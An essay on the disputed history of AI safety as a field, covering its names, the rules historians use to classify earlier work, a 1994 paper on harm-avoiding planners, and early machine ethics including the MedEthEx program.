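# Which past research counts as AI safety: how later histories include and exclude earlier work

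## What "AI safety" names and why its past is disputed

AI safety is a research field that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers study how to make learning systems behave reliably, how to tell what those systems are doing, and how to keep future systems more capable than humans from acting against people. The field has grown quickly over the past decade. Its members and critics disagree about what it includes, and therefore about which earlier research belongs to its history.

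Two accounts from 2025 trace AI safety to different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a superintelligent machine might end human life. They credit the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning those worries into technical problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, trace the field to decades of systems and safety engineering, which kept aircraft structurally sound and later dealt with the hazards of the internet. They treat the focus on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanent ruin) as a recent narrowing. Neither account can be complete, because the first does not account for the control theorists and the second does not explain why anyone began to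 fear superintelligence.

Each paper's account of the field's origin also suits its aims. Roytburg and Miller set out to measure a gap between safety research and ethics research, which requires two separate lineages. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they want a more inclusive field. They fear that framing safety around existential risk shuts out researchers, misleads the public, and leads people who doubt the forecasts to resist safety measures.

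### The terms

On the broadest definition, AI safety covers all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that many writers use the name only for work on catastrophic harms from future systems. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and many people treat it as the core of the field. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able or more useful, as opposed to safer.

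Six bodies of work sit on or near the disputed boundary:

- Machine ethics: research on building machines that make ethical decisions themselves.
- Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL): learning by trial and error while keeping risk or constraint violations low during training or use.
- Adversarial robustness: a model's resistance to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail.
- Explainable AI (XAI): methods that give people reasons for a model's outputs.
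- Fairness research: the study of how automated decisions discriminate between people, and of ways to measure and reduce it.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): training a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs.

In most of these cases, the question is whether to count outsiders' work as AI safety. With RLHF, the question is whether to exclude work that people in the field first described as an alignment success and some of them later described as capabilities work.

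### Who writes the histories

Different communities produced this work, and they remember it differently. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares AI safety, fair machine learning and the engineering of robots that work alongside people, and concludes that the three "lack a common origin".

The best-documented AI safety community formed around existential risk and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy described it in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They date it from the early 2000s and call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. In their analysis, four activities sustain it: web forums and career advice,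 forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe a typical recruit as a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading forum posts at night on how to make them safer. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, helped fund the community by committing large sums through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community continued.

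What this community reads and where it publishes affect what historians can find. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, is critical of the community even though the outlet depends mainly on Coefficient Giving, a leading funder in the same network. It reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in. Some publish first or mainly on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. A search of journals and conference proceedings will miss much of this writing. Researchers in natural language processing have also complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal computations of neural networks,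 skip the mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods.

Later writers have used the study by Ahmed and colleagues in quite different ways. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote it as an example of a definition built around catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws from it a warning about intellectual monoculture in a small group that relies on trust and reputation and has outsized influence on policy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it in a critique of how AI safety treats anti-Black racism. The study supports some of these uses better than others. Ahmed and colleagues described one community, looked at the places where it gathers, and explicitly left parallel groups aside. Their remark that practitioners generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events is therefore good evidence about those practitioners but weak evidence that nobody else does AI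 safety.

Academic machine-learning researchers wrote much of the literature on safe RL, robustness and explanation, but until recently most of them kept their distance from the existential-risk network. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that academics had written the network off as "very fringe". Some academics now describe their work as AI safety without sharing the network's worry about existential risk. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a blog post on the field's vocabulary, Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, a fellow research director at the British government's AI institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

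AI ethics scholars study discrimination, accountability, privacy and other social harms, with the FAccT conference as a main venue. Some of them have written a hostile history of AI safety from outside the field. *Whose Safety?* relies on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argued in 2024 that the movement's intellectual roots lie in a second wave of eugenics, by way of transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and related ideologies. Roytburg and Miller trace much the same lineage but judge it favorably.

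Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety and ethics, then mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But 51% of authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists, so many individuals work on both subjects even though collaborations between the camps are uncommon.

Safety engineers used the word "safety" before AI researchers did, and not all of them accept its use in "AI safety". In *AI and safety*, a post to a mailing list for system safety specialists, Ladkin (2018) objected that the features then called "AI safety" had no stated connection to harm to people, the environment or property, the usual concerns of safety. He wondered whether "reliability" was the intended meaning. His objection complicates the account that traces AI safety to safety engineering. Gyevnar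 and Kasirzadeh support that account partly by likening one cluster of papers, on how well classifiers cope with noise and outliers, to reliability engineering, but for Ladkin that likeness would be a reason not to call the work safety. Dean and colleagues find that roboticists inherited mathematical guarantees and physical redundancy from aerospace, but they count roboticists as a separate field from AI safety.

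### Boundary work

Disputes of this kind involve what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called boundary work, which means attributing selected characteristics to science to set it apart from some other activity, usually with authority or resources at stake. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) observed that philosophers had failed to agree on what separates science from everything else, while editors and funding agencies routinely made the distinction in their work. He proposed to study how scientists make it.

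One is expansion into territory that others hold. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist campaigning for public support of science, stressed that science was empirical and useful when his rival was the Church, but abstract and theoretical when his rivals were engineers and mechanics, who could point to steam engines and telegraphs.

Gieryn also describes "monopolization", which works by expelling rivals. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists cast George Combe's phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, as pseudo-science. Combe failed to get a university chair in logic and could not form a section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychology nonetheless absorbed some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe, which shows that a field can use the work of people it excludes.

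The remaining goal is to protect autonomy, which includes escaping blame. When American officials worried in 1982 that the Soviet military was benefiting from open research, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences distinguished basic university science from its technological applications and attributed the leaks to the applications. Elsewhere in the same report, to justify public funding, the panel stressed how much technology depended on basic science.

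Gieryn thought the same rhetoric would turn up between specialties within science, and AI safety has examples of each kind. Counting robustness or safe RL as AI safety gives the field a larger literature and a longer history. Yampolskiy's *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* is an example of expulsion. It calls attempts to build machines that make ethical decisions "misguided" and proposes a new science of safety engineering instead. With RLHF, the issue is blame. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger writes that alignment techniques turned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from something that needed clever prompting into a product anyone could use. Safety researchers share responsibility for what followed if RLHF counts as safety research, but if it counts as capabilities research, they can disown it or reproach the colleagues who built it.

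The dispute can also affect who gets credit, whom governments treat as experts, and who gets funded. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has directed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls navigating transformative AI, so it matters to a research group whether funders see its work as safety.

None of this requires bad faith. Gieryn insisted that the scientists he studied were not lying, since science really is both pure and applied, and a method for making classifiers robust may likewise serve both safety and sales. In Gieryn's cases, Tyndall and Combe argued about their own work with living opponents. But arguments about AI safety's past often involve retroactive classification, which means placing earlier work in a category that did not exist, or that its authors did not use, at the time. Those authors may take no part in the argument.

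### The succession of names

The field's names also helped define which research belonged to it. Yudkowsky was writing about "Friendly AI" by 2001, meaning advanced AI that its designers have made reliably beneficial. Yampolskiy used "AI safety engineering" in the title of a 2011 conference paper. Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025) credits him with coining the shorter phrase on that basis, which is a little generous because the title uses the longer one. The words "safety engineering" also don't establish that the field descends from the older profession of that name. Yampolskiy's challenge was to build systems that could prove themselves safe even while repeatedly improving their own design, a problem from the superintelligence debate.

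*Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2013) applied the label to AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a human being. It also listed the names others were already using for work on applying ethics to machines, including machine ethics, computer ethics, robot ethics and machine morals. Some researchers still use "AGI safety" to make clear which systems worry them.

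The term "alignment" came into use in late 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, still had "Friendly AI" in drafts of its research agenda on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a participant in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The same participant recalled that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested the word, but another asked Russell, who denied coining the name. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a commenter called davidad traced it to "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell published that November, and also found a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" that had only 18 citations. The dated documents are firmer evidence than the recollections, and they show that general adoption came later, with Yudkowsky using the word in 2015, the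 researcher Paul Christiano in 2016, and a newsletter and the Alignment Forum in 2018. Russell never settled on it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) preferred "robust" and "beneficial" in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and Russell later wrote of the problem of control.

Krueger writes that around 2015, people concerned with existential risk adopted the plain phrase "AI safety" to make their work respectable by widening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He points to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. This would be expansion in Gieryn's sense. Krueger is a long-standing member of the community, but he presents this as his own view and quotes nobody who described it as the plan. He adds that the widening worked too well for some, who popularised "AI existential safety" to recover the narrower meaning.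 A 2023 history, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, uses that name for the whole field.

The meanings of "AI safety" and "alignment" have changed over time. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger called "alignment" the more specific term for work on existential risk. After GPT-3, machine-learning researchers began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want, and "AI safety" again became more closely associated with existential risk. One researcher recently told Krueger that they did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff"; Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. Some groups rebranded as "AI security" after the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry began to treat "safety" as shorthand for progressive politics. Whether a 2014 robustness paper counts as AI safety has therefore depended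 partly on how the term was being used at the time of classification.

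## Rules for deciding whether earlier work belongs to a later field

Because the labels have changed so often, a historian learns little about an old paper from what people called such work at the time. Some other rule has to do the sorting. Writers on AI safety's past rely on five, usually without stating them, and each comes down to a question about the earlier work:

- Stated aim: did the authors say they wanted to prevent harm from AI?
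- Topic: did they work on a problem that AI safety researchers work on now?
- Method: did they use techniques that are distinctive of the field?
- Community: did they belong to the group of people who do AI safety?
- Causal influence: did later AI safety research depend on what they did?

A paper can meet one rule for inclusion and fail another, so two historians who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it counts as AI safety research.

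### What each rule admits

The easiest rule to apply is to classify work by its stated aim, because authors usually give one in the first page or two. This rule includes failed work along with successful work, as a history should. But authors also use introductions to persuade. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine two teams running similar experiments on present-day models, with only one team connecting its results to future systems. A historian who counted only work aimed at the safety of future systems would have to include one paper and exclude the other because of a single paragraph. Authors can also have several aims, and a technique invented to improve accuracy may prevent more accidents than any technique from a paper with "safety" in its title.

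Under a topic rule, earlier work belongs to the field if it addressed the same problem, whatever its authors intended. This helps when they gave no reasons for their work. The result depends on how broadly the historian describes the problem. "Keeping machines from hurting people" would include boiler inspection and lift brakes, while "keeping an AI agent from resisting shutdown" would exclude almost all twentieth-century AI research. A historian who has already decided which papers belong can therefore choose a description that includes them.

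A method rule counts earlier work as AI safety if it used the same techniques as the later field. This connects AI safety to work on aircraft and chemical plants, where engineers look for hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and find ways to reduce the total risk. But the rule also lets in unrelated work that uses the same techniques. Banks use anomaly detection to catch card fraud, and nobody counts their fraud departments as AI safety. The rule also leaves out people who worked by argument alone, such as Bostrom.

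Historians can check community membership through records such as co-authorship, funding and forum accounts. A rule based on membership also keeps the labels people used for their own work. Ahmed and colleagues had good reason to use it, since they set out to describe a group. It is nearly useless for earlier work, because nobody can belong to a community before it forms. The rule also counts everything members do, including work that mainly makes AI more capable, and excludes outsiders whose ideas the field adopted, such as Combe.

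The causal influence rule works backward from the later field and includes the earlier work it drew on. This can include work by people who never thought about AI. Without some limit, the rule includes far too much, since AI safety researchers depend on probability theory and calculus. It is also the hardest of the five rules to apply, because the historian has to show that somebody read the earlier work and did something different as a result.

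### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's three conceptions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini were not writing history. They wanted to settle which present research should count as AI safety, and they compared three answers:

- The Safety Conception: work counts as AI safety if, and only if, the project is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment".
- The Catastrophic Conception: the field "exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future AI systems".
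- The Engineering Conception: safety engineering has its own distinctive set of methods, and work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI.

The Safety Conception is an aim rule. The Catastrophic Conception narrows the aim to one kind of harm and one kind of system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the Engineering Conception has to be a method rule, because if it required only an intention to prevent harm, it would be the same as the Safety Conception.

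They argue that AI safety researchers profess the Safety Conception but often work with a narrower one. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which actually determines how they apply the word. For the manifest concept, they cite definitions from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a Georgetown University think tank, the US AI Safety Institute and Wikipedia, all of which mention harm, risk or unintended behavior in general.

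As evidence for the operative concept, they point out that the same Wikipedia article also singles out existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) define their field as making machine learning more beneficial, then add an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The AI Alignment Forum says it exists mainly because of the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilization. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduces the subject as "AGI safety" and describes humanity becoming the second most powerful species on Earth. They add that researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

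There is good evidence of what people say "AI safety" means, but the evidence of how they apply the term is weaker, because most of it also consists of definitions and mission statements. Better evidence of how a group applies the term would be which papers its workshops accept, whom its funders pay and whom governments invite as safety experts. Roytburg and Miller's finding that most collaborations stay within one camp is closer to this kind of evidence, though it does not show anyone's reasons. The quotations do establish that the field has two stated definitions and that its members sometimes put both in the same paragraph.

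Harding and Kirk-Giannini then use conceptual engineering, the philosophical method of asking which concept would be best to have. They want a concept that explains why the field's central research programs belong together and that helps reduce the harm AI does.

Defenders of the Safety Conception argue that a shared aim of preventing harm explains why philosophical arguments about whether agents have reason to seek power belong in the same field as technical work on anomaly detection. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains the field less well, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep connection to catastrophe. Both hate speech and bomb-making instructions, for example, come from the text that language models learned from. The Engineering Conception leaves out both the philosophical arguments and proposals such as licensing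 large training runs. A conception wider than the Safety Conception would include projects that don't aim to prevent harm, leaving nothing to unify the field.

To compare how each conception of AI safety would affect harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one organized around each conception. The community that follows the Safety Conception funds projects by their expected reduction in harm and consults anyone who knows how to reduce it. The other two rule out some projects and experts in advance. Under the Catastrophic Conception, they add, research on present models counts only if the researchers argue that its lessons will carry over to future ones. In practice, the people who make that argument already accept the Catastrophic Conception, so the requirement works as gatekeeping. AI companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation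 that would bind them now.

One objection to the Safety Conception is that it is trivial, since almost any research on the ethics of AI could claim to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply by listing work that falls outside it. Questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about harm. Some people value transparency for its own sake. Research on algorithmic recourse, which helps people understand and challenge decisions that went against them, need not lead to a better system. Accountability mainly serves justice for people already harmed, and designing new forms of political representation is an attempt to do good rather than to reduce harm. The list shows that the conception excludes something, but much of what it excludes is the work of the AI ethics community, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to bring in. They also say that AI safety research generally assumes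 that an outcome is harmful and measurable, so a scholar who disputes whether anyone can measure fairness may still be outside.

They also consider the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risk. They answer that work on this risk would lose only its automatic priority and would still win funding if it had more merit than the alternatives, though they suspect that it doesn't. This answer is less reassuring than they intend, because they also say that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist. A committee comparing projects on merit will therefore have better evidence for the ones that address present harms, however large the future harms may be.

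The comparison of the three communities is also weak because it nearly assumes its result. If a community by definition gives money to whatever is expected to reduce harm most, it will do well at reducing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no empirical evidence on whether real funders would behave that way after adopting a broader definition.

The argument from harm is irrelevant to a historian. A definition may be worth adopting because it would improve next year's research, but that is no evidence about what anyone was doing in 1994. The argument from explanation is more useful, but it starts from a list of central research programs, and the critics who dispute the field's history dispute that list too. The Safety Conception can still serve as a clear and generous version of the aim rule, though the case for it as policy doesn't make it the right rule for classifying past work.

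### Describing the past in later terms

Most of these rules put earlier work into a category its authors did not have. The philosopher Arthur Danto showed that historians cannot avoid doing much of this, though some regard it as a mistake in itself. *What did Danto show?* describes his thought experiment, in which an Ideal Chronicler knows every event as it happens and writes it all down. In 1618 the Chronicler can record that Protestants in Prague threw officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War has begun, because nobody yet knows how long the fighting will last. Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for statements that describe an event by referring to later ones. They are true, and histories are full of them. As Roth puts it, truths about a past moment keep accumulating after the moment is over. "In 2001 Yudkowsky was working on what became AI alignment" is a narrative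 sentence, and a historian can legitimately write it.

*What did Danto show?* mainly argues that Danto's cases are less special to history than his admirers think, and in doing so distinguishes two reasons why a description may have to wait. The first is that the facts may not be settled yet. When a biological population splits, no amount of information about the split reveals whether it is the start of a new species, because that depends on what happens over many generations. The second is that an observer may fail to recognize facts that are already there. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and did not notice the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left around them.

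Claims about AI safety's past differ in whether their truth depends on later work. Whether a paper founded AI safety depends on the research that later built on it. If a paper contains AI safety research, however, the evidence was already there when it was published, even if nobody then had the words to describe it that way.

Danto's argument justifies using later terms to describe what people did, but not what they meant to do. The historian Quentin Skinner called the habit of confusing the two the "mythology of prolepsis". Asard explains in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics* that the historian attends to a work's later significance instead of what its author was trying to say and do. For example, it may be fair to call Locke a founder of liberalism, but he did not intend to found it.

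Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, discusses Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who made some remarks, taken from Aristotle, about the different roles of a ruler and a sovereign people. Modern scholars have debated whether Marsilius had a doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner calls the debate meaningless because the doctrine grew out of ideas about Roman history that first appeared some two centuries after Marsilius died, so Marsilius could not have meant to contribute to that doctrine. Skinner also writes that "failing presupposes trying". By the same reasoning, a historian who faults a 1990s programmer for ignoring superintelligence has to show that the programmer was trying, or could have been trying, to deal with it.

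Skinner then goes too far. He says it is meaningless to call Locke's theory of signs an "anticipation" of Berkeley's metaphysics, because Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley. But someone who uses the word may mean only that the theories are alike, and two theories can be alike whatever their authors intended.

The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, in *A Vital Rationalist*, was wary of linking earlier and later work because they look alike. He defined a precursor as a thinker said to have gone part of the way along a path that someone else later completed, and he thought a taste for finding precursors was a symptom of incompetence. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in antiquity that the Earth goes around the Sun, but that does not make him a precursor of Copernicus, for whom moving the center was part of a whole system that changed the dimensions of the universe. Canguilhem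 wanted proof that two researchers had asked the same questions for the same reasons, using the same concepts defined by the same systems, before saying that one had finished what the other began.

Hardly any work would pass a test that required its question, reasons and concepts all to match those of the later field. Yudkowsky's 2001 work and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) would both fail, though most people would include them in any history of the field. The three criteria work better as a checklist. When someone presents an old paper as early AI safety, one can report which of the three match.

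Histories of AI safety often confuse the claim that an earlier work resembles AI safety with the claim that it led to AI safety. The aim, topic and method rules can establish only resemblance, because they compare texts. Whether a work led to the field depends on what later people read and used. Skinner accepted a claim of influence only if the later writer knew the earlier work and could not have found the ideas elsewhere or reached them alone. He thought that Hobbes's supposed influence on Locke failed this test. The test is probably too strict for ordinary use, since one can rarely prove that a person could not have thought of something unaided. Still, a resemblance without any evidence of contact is not evidence of influence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh liken modern robustness papers to reliability engineering, but they would need further evidence to show that AI safety descended from it.

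### A test case from 1994

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is a good test case because it closely resembles later AI safety work and appeared well before the field had a name. Weld and Etzioni were computer scientists at the University of Washington who worked on planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the current state of the world to a goal. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

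"The First Law of Robotics" (1994) opens with two hypothetical accidents. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Both machines follow their orders but cause harm that the orders didn't rule out.

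One remedy would be to give the planner a complete scale of better and worse outcomes. Weld and Etzioni decided against this because the planner would have to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan. Instead, they accepted any plan that reached the goal without breaking a constraint. They defined two kinds of constraint.

The command *dont-disturb* names a condition C that the agent must never make false. Write W₀ for the initial state of the world, Wⱼ for the state after the plan's jth action, and Cθ for C with particular objects filled in. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every θ:

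if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ.

For the softbot, C might be "f is on tape, or f is still a file". Deleting a file that has no tape backup would make C false, so the constraint forbids it. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it started, so *dont-disturb* constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

The planner checks each new action against every constraint before adding it to the plan. If an effect of the action might violate a constraint, the planner has four possible responses:

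- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage and can go ahead.
- Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, so the planner adds a subgoal of making that condition false first.
- Evade: the planner arranges for the constraint to hold in some other way after the action.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another route to the goal.

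Suppose the softbot considers deleting paper.tex, which has no backup. The planner cannot disavow the effect because the file exists, and it cannot confront the effect because deletion is unconditional. It must either copy the file to tape first or give up on deleting it. If no safe plan exists, the agent should refuse the user's order.

The command *restore* is weaker. The agent may disturb the condition while it works but should restore it by the end, for instance by recompressing any files it had to open. The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, then adds cleanup goals and abandons any it cannot meet. *Dont-disturb* therefore takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over *restore*.

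Weld and Etzioni acknowledged assuming that their agent has complete and correct information, that nothing changes except through its actions, and that every action has a predictable effect. Someone also has to write down what counts as harm. They did not attempt the half of Asimov's law about inaction, partly because an agent watching for every danger might never do any work.

Weld and Etzioni's paper easily satisfies the Safety Conception when judged by its stated aim, which is to stop our artifacts from harming us while they obey our orders. Weld and Etzioni also wanted autonomous agents to succeed, and warned that society will reject agents that nobody can make safe, but having this second aim does not disqualify the paper. The paper does not meet the Catastrophic Conception. Weld and Etzioni expected the problem to become more pressing as machines grew more powerful, but the harms they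 describe are lost documents and a blocked road.

Under the topic rule, the paper counts as AI safety if the field's topic is damage that an agent does while carrying out an order. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later used the heading "negative side effects" for a closely similar problem. The paper does not count if the field's topic is systems that deceive or overpower their overseers.

The rule about method is harder to apply, but on balance it counts against the paper. Planning programs already had a mechanism for stopping one subgoal from undoing another, and Weld and Etzioni extended it to threats of harm. They stress that safe planning can be formulated as a standard planning problem. They do not estimate how likely any hazard is, and there would be nothing to estimate in a world where effects are perfectly predictable. They cite Nancy Leveson's work on software safety, but only to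 ask how agent safety relates to it, and they leave the question open, which is too little to place the paper within the Engineering Conception.

The community rule excludes work from before the early 2000s, whatever its content, because the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe dates from then.

It is unclear whether "The First Law of Robotics" (1994) influenced later safety research. It was reprinted in 2009 in *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*, so somebody still thought it worth reading after fifteen years, but a reprint doesn't show that it changed anyone's research. Better evidence would be a later researcher who built on its *dont-disturb* constraint or credited the paper with drawing them to the problem. A similar idea in later work would be weaker evidence, because people can easily conclude on their own that an agent should leave things as it found them.

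Weld and Etzioni identify a "precursor" of *dont-disturb* in work by Wilensky and, at greater length, by Luria in 1988, and one of *restore* in a discussion of "clean up plans" by Hammond and colleagues. They say they added precise definitions, a way to build the constraints into ordinary planners, and an analysis of how much computation the constraints require. A rule that includes their paper because of its topic gives some reason to include Luria's too, although Luria classified the idea under "goal conflict".

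## Machine ethics and roboethics

Weld and Etzioni's planner could avoid harm that people had defined for it, while machine ethicists asked whether a machine could work out right and wrong for itself. Machine ethics took shape in the same years as Friendly AI, and for a time several writers on superintelligence described their problem as part of machine ethics. Yampolskiy then proposed AI safety engineering and called machine ethics the wrong approach.

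### Computing right and wrong

Colin Allen, one of the first machine ethicists, was a philosopher of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken graduate courses in artificial intelligence. He did not consider himself an ethicist. In an interview that the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) published, he recalled taking his idea for an article to Gary Varner, a colleague who worked on ethics. Allen had a technical question, which was whether a computer could calculate what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser published the article in 2000 as *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. It discussed a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers to moral questions from a human's. They thought the test was flawed because humans do wrong even by their own standards, so a good imitation would too.

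Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, were using the name "machine ethics" by 2004. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on the subject in autumn 2005. An early statement of purpose, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics*, suggests that all fear of machine intelligence may come from the idea of autonomous machines with no ethical dimension. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) said the field was needed first because machines' behavior has ethical consequences, and neglecting this could have serious repercussions. They pointed to South Korea's plan to put a robot in every home by 2010.

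Early work also discussed superintelligence. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), submitted to the symposium, called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of machines that might end the rough equality of intelligence among people.

The philosopher James Moor supplied the field's most widely used vocabulary in 2006. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, explain his four kinds of ethical agent:

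- Ethical impact agents are machines whose use has ethical consequences, which includes almost any machine. A kettle that can burn your hand qualifies. Moor's own example, as his fellow machine ethicist Wallach retells it, was the robot jockey that took over from human riders in Arab camel races.
- Implicit ethical agents behave well because of how someone programmed them, without representing any ethical principle. A cash machine that always dispenses the right amount acts as an honest teller would, but has no concept of honesty.
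- Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and calculate from them what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves.
- Full ethical agents are explicit agents that also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Most machine ethicists were trying to build explicit agents. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Allen sorted the designs by where the ethics comes from. In a top-down design, programmers code a moral theory directly, such as by having the machine add up expected happiness. In a bottom-up design, the machine generalizes from many cases that people have judged. Wallach and Allen thought a hybrid was the most promising. Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons is a hybrid in which the rules of war act as fixed constraints and a further module can tighten them in response to the results of earlier actions.

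### MedEthEx

The Andersons' hybrid, MedEthEx, is small enough to follow in full. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) said they built it to prevent harmful behavior by increasingly autonomous machines, to make ethical theory more precise, and to find a procedure for deciding between conflicting duties.

They had begun with a simpler program, JEREMY, named after Bentham. For every person affected by an action, JEREMY multiplied a pleasure score between −2 and 2 by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, added up the results, and recommended the action with the highest total. The team moved on because most ethicists think that this method can justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They turned to W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross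 relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger, and the team built MedEthEx to try to learn a rule for this from examples.

The program deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Someone scores each action on three duties (preventing harm, improving the patient's life, and respecting the patient's autonomy), from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Accepting a refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if false beliefs, depression or something similar has impaired it. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy.

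The team trained the program on four cases where they considered the right answer settled. The last column gives the right action's score minus the other action's score for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| The refusal | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with long-standing religious objections refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
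| A patient who believes a false rumor refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| A patient who has convinced himself that he has no cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| A patient who seems depressed refuses safe surgery on a facial growth that has damaged his career and social life | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

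Swapping the two actions in each case produced four examples of a wrong choice. The learning program then searched for conditions that cover all the right choices and none of the wrong ones. Write h, b and a for the differences in harm, benefit and autonomy between one action and its alternative. Leaving out bounds that every case meets, the program learned to prefer the action if at least one of these lines is true:

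- a ≥ 3
- h ≥ −1, b ≥ −3 and a ≥ −1
- h ≥ 1 and a ≥ −2
- b ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2

The health worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life.

One case outside the training set is a patient who refuses a drug because of a false rumor. The drug would prevent some harm but not otherwise improve his life. Trying again scores +1, 0 and −1, and accepting scores −1, 0 and +1. The difference in favor of trying again is 2, 0, −2, which satisfies the third line. The difference in favor of accepting is −2, 0, 2, which satisfies no line, so the program recommends trying again. If the same patient had refused for considered and well-informed reasons, accepting would score +2 on autonomy. The difference in its favor would then be −2, 0, 3, which satisfies the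 first line, so the program would recommend accepting.

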